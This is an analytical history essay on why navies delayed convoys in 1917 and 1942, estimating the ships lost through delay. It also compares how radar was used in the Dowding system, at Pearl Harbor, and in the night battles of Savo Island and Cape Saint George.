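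Convoys were also easier to steer away from danger. The Naval Staff history of July 1917 explains that masters of independent ships received their approach routes from consuls and officers abroad, who could not know where submarines would be three weeks later. A convoy's ocean escort could receive new warnings by wireless and change course. Independent ships quite often sailed into the spot where a submarine had sunk another ship a few hours before. On one approach route west of Ireland, submarines sank five ships between July 15 and 17, all sailing alone and one of them, the *Ribston*, without wireless.

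### Why large convoys need fewer escorts per ship

Escorts guard the edge of a convoy, which grows only with the square root of the number of merchant ships inside. If each ship takes up an area *a*, then *N* ships arranged in a circle fill an area of *Na*, and the circle's edge is 2√(π*Na*) long. The Admiralty had instead assumed that escorts had to increase in proportion to the number of merchant ships.

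A circular convoy of twenty ships might be two miles across, with an edge 6.3 miles long, so six escorts would each guard about a mile. At the same spacing, a convoy of eighty ships would be four miles across with an edge of 12.6 miles, so twelve escorts could guard it just as closely. If four of the small convoys merged and kept all 24 escorts, each escort would guard only about half a mile. Escorts actually patrol some way outside the merchant ships, which favors the large convoy even more, because this adds the same length to the perimeter of a convoy of any size.

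Patrick Blackett, a physicist who became head of the Admiralty's operational research in December 1941, reached this result from the records. According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, he began with a statistical study of how well escorts and aircraft protected convoys, and noticed that convoy size mattered. He tested the conclusion by asking himself how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic. Another analyst later supplied the argument about edges and interiors.

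Blackett later recalled dividing the convoys of the previous two years at forty ships. The smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 percent of them, while the larger averaged 54 and lost 1.1 percent. The American analysts found the same pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column here assumes that convoys in each group averaged the middle of the range:

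| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

A convoy lost about one ship on the way across, whatever its size. The number of escorts hardly varied, so stronger protection for the big convoys can't explain the result. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* (2013) plots attacks from 1941 and 1942 and shows losses rising very little as convoys grew from 20 to 65 ships. Most of that rise came from the largest convoys, which tended to be slower.

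The rule depended on how the Germans attacked. Their best commanders slipped through the escort screen and picked out ships one at a time, so extra merchant ships made little difference to the number they sank. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) describes British wartime studies of a more dangerous tactic, in which a whole pack would stand off and fire long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships. A bigger and denser convoy would then have been a better target. The paper's computer simulation, fitted to two real convoy battles, supports the British fears. The Germans never adopted the tactic. Lloyd and colleagues attribute this partly to the cult of the individual ace and partly to the fact that no one in the U-boat force was doing Blackett's kind of research.

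The Admiralty accepted larger convoys in the spring of 1943, within months of Blackett's finding. But early in 1918 the navy had printed, and then ignored, a mathematical analysis of convoy defense by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, which Waters later found in the Admiralty's vaults. If that analysis counts as the first good evidence, the delay was about 25 years.

### What three months cost in 1917

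Suppose that Jellicoe had approved convoys at the end of January 1917 instead of the end of April, and that everything afterwards had happened at the same pace, three months earlier. The monthly sailings in *Appendix A Convoy System* then give the number of additional Atlantic crossings in convoy:

| 1917 | Actual convoy sailings | Sailings if three months earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
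| February | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| March | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| April | 0 | 266 | 266 |
| May | 28 | 666 | 638 |
| June | 60 | 1,075 | 1,015 |
| July | 266 | 1,040 | 774 |
| August | 666 | 948 | 282 |
| Total | 1,020 | 4,083 | 3,063 |

The next assumption is the risk to each of those 3,063 crossings. It was about 1 percent in convoy, and the Naval Staff history implies about 3 percent for ships sailing alone in July. The 10 percent loss rate before convoys that the Admiralty announced in 1918 is too high for an average single crossing. About 130 ocean-going ships were arriving each week, and if as many were leaving, there were some 1,130 crossings a month. At an average of 5,150 tons per ship, calculated from the Admiralty's Atlantic totals, that is 5.8 million tons. *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (Abbatiello, 2016) gives British figures for all Allied and neutral losses to submarines, which average about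 600,000 tons a month from May to July. Even if all the ships sunk had been in Britain's ocean trade, the loss rate would have been only just over 10 percent. If half the tonnage was, the rate was about 5 percent.

The earlier start would have saved about 60 ships, or 315,000 tons, if the loss rate for ships sailing independently was 3 percent, and about 120 ships, or 630,000 tons, if it was 5 percent. That equals two weeks to a month of sinkings at the mid-1917 rate. April would still have been a disaster, because the system would have been just starting up and the 266 extra ships in convoy would have meant only 5 to 11 fewer sinkings. Most of the reduction in losses would have come from May to July.

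Convoys also wasted ships' time, and the estimate should account for that. American coastal convoys in June 1943 carried only 69 percent of the cargo that the same ships could have carried by sailing alone. According to *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, if independent ships were lost at a rate of 20 percent per month at sea and convoyed ships at 4 percent, the convoyed ships would take six or seven months to deliver more cargo in total. A navy sure of a very short war could therefore have had a good reason to refuse convoys.

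If convoys added ten days to a round voyage, the 3,063 extra crossings would have used about 15,000 days of ships' time. Each ship saved in the early summer of 1917 could have carried cargo for the roughly 500 days left in the First World War. Saving 60 ships would therefore have added 30,000 days, and saving 120 would have added 60,000, less the time lost if submarines sank some of them later. Starting convoys early would have gained at least twice as much ship time as it used, without counting the crews and cargoes saved.

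### Testing the estimate

The weakest assumption is that the Admiralty could have found enough escorts. The flotillas that protected Atlantic convoys had 91 vessels in July 1917 and 170 by November, but 28 of the 91 were American destroyers that were not available in April. British patrol vessels could have filled some of the gap, but the convoy system would probably have grown more slowly than it did that summer. If the navy had escorted only half of the extra crossings, the saving would have been between 30 and 60 ships.

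More escorts also made later convoys safer, so a loss rate from the whole war might understate the risk to early ones. Atlantic convoys lost 1.3 percent of their ships from July to December 1917, 1.0 percent in the first half of 1918 and 0.7 percent from July to October. Using the 1.3 percent rate lowers the estimate by fewer than ten ships. A report by Sims from August 1917, in the collection of the Naval History and Heritage Command, already put losses on all convoy routes at less than half of 1 percent of more than 10,000 ships.

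Aircraft make it harder to isolate the effect of convoys in the Second World War than in 1917. In late 1942, German submarines torpedoed 0.6 ships a day in the convoys they were shadowing when aircraft were present, and 1.75 a day when aircraft were absent. In the First World War, aircraft did not regularly accompany most coastal convoys until the middle of 1918, and the Atlantic convoys had low losses well before then.

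The season matters more for anyone who measures the benefit of convoys from the April peak. Sinkings fell by nearly a third from April to May, when only 28 ships crossed the Atlantic in convoy, so ocean convoys can't have caused that drop. The estimate avoids this problem by comparing ships in convoy with ships alone, rather than one month with another. Convoys lost 1.2 percent of their ships from November 1917 to February 1918 and just under 1 percent from May to August 1918, so they didn't depend on good weather or short nights.

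Speed could bias the comparison in either direction. The fastest merchant ships sailed alone because they were hard to catch, which makes sailing alone look safer than it was for an ordinary ship. The slowest ships also sailed alone on most routes, which makes sailing alone look more dangerous. North Atlantic convoys on northerly routes in 1942 and 1943 give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The 7-knot convoys lost 1.9 ships each on average, and the 9½-knot convoys lost 1.3. A difference of that size could shift the estimate but could not produce a three- or fivefold gap by itself.

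Comparing ships in the same waters in the same month is the best way to control for differences between routes. Off the west and south-west of Ireland in July 1917, according to the Naval Staff, escorts brought in 105 ships on the navy's list of valuable vessels. Submarines torpedoed and sank ten others from the list, none of which had an escort. If each escorted ship had faced a 3 percent risk of loss, the chance of all 105 arriving would have been about one in 25. Most of these ships were not in full ocean convoys, though. Escorted ships could also still be lost. On July 7 a submarine sank the *Condesa* on the south-western approach while a destroyer was escorting it.

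The last difficulty is that submarines could switch to other ships. As convoys spread, German commanders turned from homeward to outward traffic and, in early 1918, as Abbatiello describes, to coastal waters where convoys were splitting up for their separate ports. Convoys therefore put unprotected ships in more danger, so comparing the two groups overstates the benefit of convoys. But switching targets did not fully make up for the sinkings that convoys prevented. Allied losses of ships over 500 tons fell from 226 in April 1917 to 87 in September, while the number of submarines at sea, by Waters's count, kept rising until the end of the year.

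If submarines had made up for a quarter of the prevented sinkings by sinking other ships, the estimate with enough escorts would fall to between 45 and 90 ships, and the estimate with half the extra crossings would fall to between about 23 and 45. Britain and its allies therefore probably lost between about 23 and 90 ocean-going ships because of a three-month delay.

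## The US Navy repeats the delay in 1942

Britain went to war with Germany on September 3, 1939, and began sending merchant ships in convoy within days. According to *The U.S. Navy, the Neutrality Patrol, and Atlantic Fleet Escort Operations, 1939-1941* (Hussey, 1991), German commanders thought the British system would not be fully running until October and expected to sink some ships sailing alone before then.

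When the United States entered the war in December 1941, its navy had far better evidence for convoys than the Admiralty had in early 1917. Convoys had worked in one world war and in two years of another, and American destroyers had been escorting Atlantic convoys since September. Yet merchant ships on the American East Coast kept sailing alone until the spring of 1942, and coastal convoys did not become a comprehensive system until late August.

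### Operation Drumbeat

Germany declared war on the United States on December 11, 1941. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, wanted to send twelve large ones to American waters at once, but his superiors allowed him only six. The first five arrived in mid-January, in Operation *Paukenschlag* (Drumbeat).

In *The Campaign in American Waters*, a chapter of the British official history, Stephen Roskill quotes the war diary of a submarine captain, Hardegen. On the night of January 18, off Cape Hatteras in North Carolina, Hardegen saw about twenty steamships, some with their lights on. He sank three and thought it a pity that ten or twenty more submarines were not there to help. No more than about twelve submarines were off the American coast at any one time in those early months.

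The worldwide figures in this table come from *Appendix O* of the British official history. Most of the other figures come from a US Navy study, *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, with some from Roskill and from the navy's diary for the coast. Tonnages are in gross tons.

| 1942 | Ships sunk by submarines, all oceans | Losses in American waters | Protection on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
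| January | 62 | East Coast: 14 ships, 100,000 tons | Patrols |
| February | 85 | East Coast: over 100,000 tons; first attacks in the Caribbean | Patrols |
| March | 95 | East Coast: 28 ships, 159,000 tons; Gulf and Caribbean: 15 ships, 92,000 tons | Patrols |
| April | 74 | East Coast: 24 ships, 138,000 tons | Daylight runs between guarded anchorages |
| May | 125 | East Coast: 23,000 tons; Gulf: 41 ships, 220,000 tons; Caribbean: 170,000 tons | Convoys between Norfolk and Key West from May 14 |
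| June | 144 | Falling in the Gulf, rising in the Caribbean | Same |
| July | 96 | Whole western Atlantic: 230,000 tons | Convoys extended to the Gulf and Caribbean |
| August | 108 | Whole western Atlantic: 84 ships, 407,000 tons; none on the coast from Nova Scotia to Florida | Connected system from New York to Trinidad at the end of the month |

### The figure of 585 ships

Citing Dönitz's memoirs, Miller, Jappert and Jackson (2023) write in *Beating Drumbeat* that German submarines sank 585 ships, totaling 3,080,934 tons, in US waters from January to July 1942. In *Appendix O*, the ships sunk by submarines in all oceans from January to June add up to exactly the same number and tonnage. The figures are therefore correct for the whole world over those six months, including Japanese sinkings in the Indian Ocean, but were mislabeled as German sinkings in US waters through July. Including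 July would add another 96 ships to the worldwide total.

The number of ships that submarines sank in American waters depends on how those waters are defined. The US Navy study uses a "US Strategic Area" that takes in much of the western Atlantic, including Canadian waters and the Caribbean. Its averages imply that submarines sank between 430 and 490 ships there in the first half of the year, and about 640 in the first nine months. Far fewer were sunk off the East Coast alone. Counts differ even for a single month on that coast. The navy's diary gives 27 sinkings in March in one place, but its percentages a few pages later work out to 39, apparently because they include waters further offshore.

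### How the sinkings moved

When convoys began between Norfolk and Key West, the submarines left for places where ships still sailed alone. East Coast losses fell from 138,000 tons in April to 23,000 in May. That month, about four submarines at a time, on average, sank 41 ships in the Gulf of Mexico. About 75 ships were at sea in the Gulf on a typical day, so at that rate a ship would have lasted less than two months there on average.

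Convoys reached the Gulf in July, and by August more than half the losses in the western Atlantic were in the Caribbean. Of the 23 ships that submarines sank east of Trinidad that month, 20 were sailing alone. But submarines also sank 14 ships in convoy in the Windward Passage, between Cuba and Haiti. According to HistoryNet, Dönitz had called off the East Coast offensive on July 19, after the Allies sank seven submarines in about two weeks.

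Convoys reduced monthly losses in the western Atlantic despite this movement. About 600 ships were at sea there at any time. In the first half of the year, about 360 sailed alone and 240 sailed in convoy. Each month submarines sank 20 percent of the ships sailing alone and 4 percent of those in convoy, or about 80 ships in total. From July to September, only 120 sailed alone. The number of submarines had risen from about 30 to 50, and the monthly loss rates had risen to 33 percent for ships alone and 6 percent for ships in convoy. Yet total sinkings fell to about 70 a month because so many more ships sailed in convoy, and each submarine sank half as many ships as before.

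Starting the East Coast convoys in February would have saved fewer ships than were lost there in March and April, because some of the submarines would have gone to the Gulf earlier. But the longer voyage would have left them less time on patrol, at least until German supply submarines began refueling them in the spring.

### What the officers on the coast knew

The Eastern Sea Frontier, under Rear Admiral Adolphus Andrews, was the naval command responsible for the East Coast. Its staff knew of the evidence for convoys. The February chapter on convoys in their war diary opens with the statement that there is "one classic procedure" for defending merchant ships against submarines (Eastern Sea Frontier, 1942). The diarist wrote that the First World War had demonstrated the value of convoys and that British experience since 1939 had confirmed it.

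On February 12 Admiral Ernest King, the commander in chief of the US Fleet, directed Andrews to submit a plan for coastal convoys. Andrews consulted the commandants of the naval districts along the coast, and all of them opposed starting immediately, though some more strongly than others. In late February he advised King not to attempt convoys until he had enough suitable escorts. He counted 120 to 130 merchant ships a day that needed protection. He needed at least 64 escorts and had 28 possible ones, only nine of which could make 14 knots. He suggested that ships stay close to shore and pass the most dangerous points by daylight, and that convoys start only if that failed.

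King agreed on March 6 to postpone convoys. The next day Vice Admiral Royal Ingersoll, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, advised that he too thought a comprehensive system had to wait, but he preferred coastal convoys to hunting submarines with patrols and recommended starting partial convoys for especially valuable cargoes. A conference in Washington then drew up a full plan, which would need 31 destroyers and 47 smaller escorts. On the day the conference reported, the Eastern Sea Frontier had three destroyers, all on temporary loan, and eight small submarine chasers.

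The diary chapter *March 1942* (1942) records how poorly the navy's placement of destroyers matched the danger. In March, 519 ships completed the crossing to England, and submarines torpedoed only one, a straggler. The Atlantic Fleet had about 60 destroyers fit for duty, and between 20 and 27 of them were stationed along the northern route from Maine to Londonderry. Andrews could use about two a day. Another quarter of the available destroyers were in his area, but he could not use them because they had other duties with the fleet. The *Dahlgren*, which he did receive, was supposed to stay for a week but left after about three days.

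By April 10 Andrews was writing to the Secretary of the Navy that "Escorting of vessels must be adopted". In that letter, the Eastern Sea Frontier's *Submarine Activities on the Atlantic Coast* (1942), he also suggested stopping tanker sailings if he did not get more escorts soon. King had already approved the conference's plan and set May 15 as the start of convoys south of Norfolk. But the Eastern Sea Frontier diary records that on April 29 Andrews asked King to postpone the start again. He thought the escorts he had collected, including nine destroyers, five corvettes and ten trawlers, were too few to protect the convoys while also carrying out rescues and attacking submarines.

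The first convoy sailed on May 14 anyway. This sequence suggests that King was not responsible for the whole delay, since he asked for a plan a month after the sinkings began and later kept to his date when the officer on the spot wanted to wait. The Navy took about twelve weeks from the first sinking in the western Atlantic to decide on convoys, six more to start them, and another fifteen to connect them into one system.

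### Whether a weak convoy was worse than none

On March 19 Admiral Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord, told King that convoys were urgently needed and that weakly escorted ones were better than none. King held that "inadequately escorted convoys were worse than none", which Roskill calls the exact opposite of everything the British had learned. Andrews's staff agreed with King, writing in April that such convoys would be large, attractive and badly defended targets.

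Some recent experience supported them. In late February a submarine found convoy ON 67 northeast of Newfoundland and called in others. Over three days they sank eight ships, six of them large tankers, without losing a submarine. American officers who had learned about convoys in the North Atlantic had good reason to fear what a pack could do to a thinly escorted convoy.

Submarines on the American coast, however, were usually scattered and hunting alone. By the sighting estimate given earlier, a lone submarine would find a convoy of twenty ships about one-seventh as often as it would find the same ships sailing separately, so the convoy would lose more ships only if the submarine sank more than seven times as many at each encounter. Coastal traffic was easier to find than this estimate assumes, because ships had to pass a few known points such as Cape Hatteras, but the ships in a convoy passed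 each point together rather than at twenty separate times.

The British had tried weak convoys because they had little choice. Miller and colleagues write that by the end of 1940 the British had relearned that ships were safer in convoy than alone, however light the escort. The best American evidence came from the convoys that Andrews had wanted to delay. From May to September, about 1,800 ships a month sailed in US coastal convoys, and submarines sank about 12 a month, or 0.7 percent per trip. More escorts arrived during the summer, so the low loss rate may partly reflect a larger force than Andrews had in April, but East Coast losses had already fallen sharply in May.

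A preference for hunting also made escorts seem scarcer than they were, because Andrews wanted enough ships to chase submarines as well as guard a convoy. The Admiralty had made the same mistake. In March 1942 it prepared a review for Admiral Harold Stark, the new commander of American naval forces in Europe, and listed the comparative failure of hunting forces as the first lesson. The Admiralty called this "one of the hardest of all the lessons of the war to swallow", because hunting appealed to every naval officer and escort work was humdrum.

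### Coastal lights and divided command

German submarines preferred to attack on the surface at night, when the glow of coastal towns showed them the outlines of passing ships. According to *Admiral Ernest J. King* (Cox, 2017), the government at first refused to order a blackout because business owners feared for the tourist trade. Miller and colleagues found that some places were still lit in May. Ships also kept using their radios freely. A shortage of warships cannot explain these failures, so they are among the clearest signs of inertia in the campaign, although civilians were responsible for much of it.

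Aircraft were scarce too, and the rules for using them made matters worse. Between the wars, the Army had won control of land-based military aircraft, while the Navy had kept those that served the fleet. Agreements from that period also limited Army training flights to within 100 miles of the coast unless the Navy approved. As a result, when submarines arrived, the Army had the most suitable long-range aircraft, but its crews had trained almost entirely to bomb targets on land. The Army eventually provided about 50 bombers, but at first they flew only two patrols a day from each of three airfields, without radar.

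Command of the ships was also divided. Andrews was responsible for protecting merchant ships, but Ingersoll controlled the destroyers and could withdraw them at short notice, and the district commandants had their own small craft. In mid-April Andrews proposed convoys for the dangerous stretch between Cape Lookout and Chesapeake Bay, and calculated that they would use only about half the suitable vessels in the local district. The district's commandant replied that he had neither the ships nor the men, and that most of what Andrews wanted was practically in effect already.

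### The case for King

King had two oceans to defend. Until the Battle of Midway in June 1942, many of his escorts were in the Pacific, where Japan threatened the route to Australia. The US had also given Britain fifty old destroyers in 1940. When the two navies compared their requirements in March 1942, the Americans had 122 escorts and needed 590, while the British had 383 and needed 725.

King also gave troopships priority over cargo. Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Naval Committee, defended this decision in June in a statement that the Navy had approved. He asked who would call it unsound when the Navy had not lost one soldier, according to the newspaper report *Fighting U-Boats*. Thousands of people could have died if a troopship had been torpedoed, so taking destroyers away from the troop convoys would have been a serious risk. Cox adds that the Navy no longer had the hundreds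 of small submarine chasers it had built in the First World War, and that most of the criticism of King is undeserved.

This is a stronger defense than Jellicoe had, because Andrews's force, unlike the Admiralty's in 1917, grew substantially before convoys began. But much of the growth came from decisions the two navies could have made sooner. The British had offered ten corvettes by mid-January and two dozen trawlers in early February. Cox, who is otherwise sympathetic, calls King's initial refusal of the small British escorts arguably arrogant. On March 6 the commander of an American task force suggested sending Atlantic convoys every seven days instead of every six, which would free two escort groups for the coast but cut British imports by 30,000 tons a month. The Allies made the change on April 16, nearly six weeks later.

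The Navy could not get new escorts quickly. At a White House meeting on June 23, recorded in Douglas (1942), *Notes on Conference at the White House*, King pressed for more escort vessels. The shipping officials answered that building them would take up the berths and steel for 100 to 150 cargo ships, and that none would be ready before early 1943. Before the war, President Franklin Roosevelt had urged the Navy to build small craft for coastal defense, but its leaders preferred large destroyers and thought industry could produce small vessels quickly if needed.

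That same month General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, warned King that the losses off the Atlantic seaboard and in the Caribbean "now threaten our entire war effort", as quoted in Sea History (1993). Marshall feared that another month or two of such losses would leave too few ships to carry American forces to the fighting. His warning was justified, since June was the worst month of the war for sinkings by submarines. But the East Coast convoys had already started in May, so his warning could not have prompted them, though it may have helped to extend them.

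The American delay is good evidence that a navy can ignore a proven defense during a major war, but weaker evidence about how leaders behave when they fear their country may not survive. Submarines could have starved Britain but not the United States, and American leaders were still fairly confident about their coastal shipping that winter. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's adviser, saw the danger more clearly from London. On April 14 he cabled the president that the Allies had lost 1.2 million tons in three months and that he doubted anything short of convoys would do.

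### A failure to learn

Ignorance of British methods cannot explain the delay. An American naval mission had been in London since August 1940, and the Admiralty's policy, which Roskill helped carry out as a staff officer, was to give it virtually everything the British knew. The US Navy Department printed British doctrine for its own ships before Pearl Harbor.

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch tried to explain why the US Navy did so little with all it knew. The campaign is one of five disasters in the book, and Doughty's *A Review Essay on Military Misfortunes* lists Gallipoli and the fall of France among the others. The book's central distinction, quoted in Sloan (2019), is between failing to learn, failing to anticipate and failing to adapt. Cohen and Gooch treat the American campaign as a failure to learn, and they attribute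 it more to the Navy's organizational structure than to King's temper or his dislike of the British.

On their account, the Americans readily adopted British equipment and tactics but missed the lesson about organization. The British had combined intelligence, the routing of merchant ships, escorts and naval air patrols into one closely connected system. American officers could learn British tactics from manuals, but no one in their navy below King had authority over all these parts. The Navy did not fill this gap until May 1943, when King created the Tenth Fleet, a headquarters with no ships that ran the whole campaign against submarines. Before then, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic*, the different services did not coordinate their work well enough.

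The organizational explanation fits the borrowed destroyers and the quarrel over aircraft well. King's hostility to Britain, which Legion Magazine calls legendary, is harder to blame, because he was highly receptive when the British sent Commander Rodger Winn to argue for a central room to track submarines, and the Navy quickly built one. But the organizational explanation accounts less well for the delay in starting convoys. Losses on the East Coast fell a year before the Tenth Fleet existed, under much the same divided command, once King had set a date for convoys to start and Andrews had pooled his escorts. The belief that weak convoys were dangerous probably did more to delay convoys than the command structure did.

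### How the lessons of 1917 and 1918 were lost

The Admiralty also forgot what it had learned. Waters blames this partly on what happened to its Historical Section, which was supposed to turn wartime records into guidance for officers. The Treasury closed the section in 1925 to save money. Lord Beatty, then First Sea Lord, paid the staff himself for some months, but the navy eventually kept only two officers, who spent much of their time answering minor inquiries. Waters writes that they abandoned their history of naval operations after reaching 1916.

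He overstates this a little, because the Naval Staff did print histories of home waters that run into the summer of 1917. Jellicoe's memoir and Newbolt's official history, with its tables of convoy losses, were also on sale. Any officer who wanted to know whether convoys had worked could find out. The gap was in the details of 1918, when submarines increasingly attacked on the surface at night and crossed the ocean to the American coast, and convoys with aircraft overhead were almost immune.

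Those details would have been useful in 1939. By 1935 the Admiralty was confident that Asdic, now called sonar, had "virtually extinguished the submarine menace". But Asdic could detect only submerged submarines less than a mile away. Waters says the Admiralty and the Air Ministry took a year of rising losses to realize that submarines were attacking mostly at night, on the surface. He was a naval airman when the war began, and he recalled that his professional education had taught him nothing about convoys.

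Britain's quick start in 1939 shows that a navy can forget much of what it knew about a defense and still keep its decision to use it. The US Navy did not extend even that decision to the American coast. American planners had spent most of the interwar years preparing to fight Japan, and the Navy abolished its separate Atlantic Fleet in 1922. Hussey recounts that in August 1939 the Navy's General Board reported on whether the service was ready for war. The report rated the Navy's depth charges as adequate but did not assess its ability to fight submarines.

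## Radar in two night battles

Using radar took far more practice than sailing in convoy, because a set protected nobody until operators, plotters and commanders had learned to work as a team.

### Britain's air defense in 1940

By the summer of 1940 Britain had an air defense system that used radar to direct fighters to incoming aircraft. Historians often call it the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command. Operators at Chain Home, a line of radar stations along the coast, used echoes to estimate the distance, direction, height and number of aircraft, then telephoned the figures to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Neighboring stations often reported the same raid in slightly different places, so the filter room's staff merged their reports into a single track. The staff also had to identify the British aircraft.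 A device called Pip-squeak helped by making the fighters' radios transmit at set times, so that ground stations could locate them.

The filter room passed each track to regional operations rooms, where a controller chose a squadron, ordered it into the air and steered it by radio until the pilots could see the enemy. Chain Home faced out to sea, so Observer Corps volunteers followed the raiders by eye and ear once they crossed the coast. According to Naval Gazing's *Information, Communication and Naval Warfare Part 2* (2018), about 30 percent of fighters typically found their targets during the Battle of France, compared with about 90 percent under the Dowding system.

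The Germans had more advanced radar sets than the British, but they divided their night defenses into separate cells, each with one fighter and two radars. Each cell could handle only one bomber at a time, so the British sent all their bombers through the same few cells.

Britain had built most of its system before the war. In February 1935 an experiment near Daventry showed that a receiver on the ground could detect radio waves reflected by a bomber. From 1936 the RAF practiced interceptions at Biggin Hill using simulated radar reports. About twenty Chain Home stations were working when war broke out in September 1939, and the RAF had exercised the system that summer. Boslaugh writes in *The Beginnings of Naval Fighter Direction* that the RAF worked out its procedures methodically under Dowding, while the Royal Navy's grew from the bottom up.

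Despite all this preparation, a false alarm in the first week of the war led Spitfires to shoot down two British Hurricanes. Fighter Command then had ten months to correct its mistakes before the Battle of Britain. The system is therefore better evidence of what a government can do with five years' warning than of how fast it can act once it is under attack.

### The report from Opana

The US Army was building a similar system in Hawaii in 1941, but it was not yet working. On the morning of December 7, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating a mobile radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. They were due to stop at seven, but the truck taking them to breakfast was late, so they kept the set running for practice. At 7:02 they detected a very large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. *Radar Contact*, DeGering's history of early American radar and fighter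 control, reproduces the plot from Opana.

Elliott telephoned the Army's information center near Honolulu, but the people who should have plotted his report had left at seven. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot who had worked there only once before. He knew that American bombers were due from California that morning, assumed the radar had detected them, and told the crew not to worry. The first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor about fifty minutes after the first echo.

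Tyler's guess was reasonable, because American bombers were on their way from nearly the same direction. A working center would have had officers from the Navy and the bomber force who could say where their own aircraft were, but nobody had assigned them. Most of the Army's fighters were on four hours' notice, so even a correct warning would have come too late for them. A warning could still have given gun crews time to reach their guns and sailors time to close watertight doors. The Army knew what such a center should look like, because there was one in Philadelphia in 1940, which DeGering pictures.

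Hawaii was at peace that morning, so its officers may have lacked the motive to hurry. The night battles in the Solomon Islands, in the South Pacific, are a harder test because the crews there were already at war.

### Savo Island and Cape Saint George

In *Technology, Behavior, and Effectiveness in Naval Warfare* (2026), the political scientists Severini and Biddle compared two of these battles to find out how much depends on a navy's equipment and how much on the people using it. Both were night surface actions between mainly American forces and Japanese ships supporting troops on a disputed island. In both, the Americans and their allies had radar and more tonnage, while the Japanese had better torpedoes but no radar.

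| | Savo Island, August 9, 1942 | Cape Saint George, November 25, 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Allied ships | 8 cruisers, 9 destroyers | 5 destroyers |
| Japanese ships | 7 cruisers, 1 destroyer | 5 destroyers |
| Allied advantage in tonnage | More than 85% | About 26% |
| Allied losses | 4 heavy cruisers sunk; 1 cruiser and 2 destroyers damaged | None |
| Japanese losses | None sunk; 3 cruisers damaged | 3 destroyers sunk; 1 damaged |

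Judging by tonnage alone, the Allies should have won more easily at Savo. Instead, they suffered a defeat more one-sided than almost 90 percent of the naval battles in a dataset going back to the seventeenth century.

At Savo, Rear Admiral Victor Crutchley, a British officer, was guarding the transports that had landed American marines on Guadalcanal and Tulagi. He had never commanded American ships, and he neither met their captains beforehand nor issued a battle plan. He expected submarines, so he split his force into three groups to cover the entrances to the sound, although the nearest Japanese submarine was hundreds of miles away. Two destroyers with radar, the *Blue* and the *Ralph Talbot*, kept watch to the northwest. The crews had worked for almost 48 hours, and the Allied admirals expected any attack to come in the morning, so they let half the men at the guns and radars rest. That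 evening Crutchley took his own cruiser away to a conference. He left Captain Howard Bode of the *Chicago* in charge, but Bode went to bed, and Crutchley had not told the captains of the northern group about the change.

At 12:53 a.m. lookouts on the Japanese flagship *Chokai* sighted the *Blue* at 10,900 yards through large night binoculars. Vice Admiral Gunichi Mikawa held his fire and led his line of ships past the *Blue*, which came within 5,000 yards without detecting them. The *Blue*'s crew had found bombers at 27,000 yards with its radar that same day, so the radar was not broken. A warning at 12:53 would have given the southern cruisers 45 minutes, and a trained crew could man its guns in three to six minutes.

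The Japanese opened fire on the southern group at 1:43. Bode, woken by the attack, warned nobody, and the northern group was also unprepared when the Japanese reached it a few minutes later. Some captains hesitated to shoot because they could not tell which ships were friendly. The American destroyer *Bagley* did hit an Allied cruiser, the *Canberra*, with a torpedo. In 33 minutes the 32 large Japanese guns fired 1,020 rounds, while 44 Allied guns of the same size fired 107.

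Fifteen months later, off Cape Saint George, Captain Arleigh Burke commanded five destroyers whose captains had rehearsed his plan many times. The *Dyson* made radar contact at 1:41 a.m. Burke sent one division in to attack and kept the other in support. At 1:56 the leading ships fired fifteen torpedoes from just under 6,000 yards and turned away. A Japanese lookout saw the Americans four minutes later, moments before the torpedoes struck. Japanese torpedoes could travel almost three times as far as Burke's, but the crews could not use that range because they had not found a target.

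Severini and Biddle also estimated what would have happened at Savo if the Allies had avoided their main mistakes. In this counterfactual, Crutchley believes a report that Japanese ships are coming, stays with his force, gives his captains orders in advance and keeps his ships in one line. His picket destroyers are farther forward, and their operators use their radar to its full technical potential. The Allies then sink all eight Japanese ships in less than fifteen minutes and lose two cruisers, with a third damaged. They conclude that leadership, organization and crew skill decided both battles, but that equipment also mattered. By their estimate, if the Japanese ships had been 50 percent heavier, they would have beaten even this better Allied force.

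The counterfactual changes too many things at once to show how much of the improvement is due to radar. Concentrating the ships and telling captains who was in command might have prevented much of the disaster even without radar. The counterfactual also gives Crutchley's force almost perfect radar operators. A commander in August 1942 could have issued a battle plan that evening, but training a radar crew would have taken longer.

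### How similar the two battles were

The radar at the two battles differed more than Severini and Biddle suggest. They write that the sensors at Cape Saint George were not much different from those at Savo, because one cruiser at Savo, the *San Juan*, already had the same type of SG search radar as Burke's destroyers. But Crutchley had stationed the *San Juan* near the transports, away from the fighting, and the picket destroyers at Savo carried the older SC radar.

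On an SC set, the operator watched a line of light across a small screen. An echo made a spike on the line, and its position gave the distance. To find the direction, the operator turned the antenna and judged where the spike was tallest. The beam was about 30 degrees wide, so at 10,000 yards it covered a strip of sea about 5,200 yards wide, and the echo from a ship could merge with the echo from an island in the same strip. The SG's beam was 5.6 degrees wide and covered only about 1,000 yards at that distance. The SG also had a plan position indicator, a round screen that showed the surroundings as a map with the ship at the center. Its operator could see a coastline and a column of ships in front of it at the same time.

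Savo Sound was full of islands and friendly ships, so the *Blue*'s operators had a much harder job than Burke's did on the open sea. Severini and Biddle calculate that they could have detected Mikawa at 19,300 yards, but that is the distance to the horizon, the most they could hope for from a long-wave set. Even a detection at 5,000 yards, though, would probably have given the cruisers enough time to man their guns. The weaker radar helps explain the operators' failure, but it did not make that failure inevitable.

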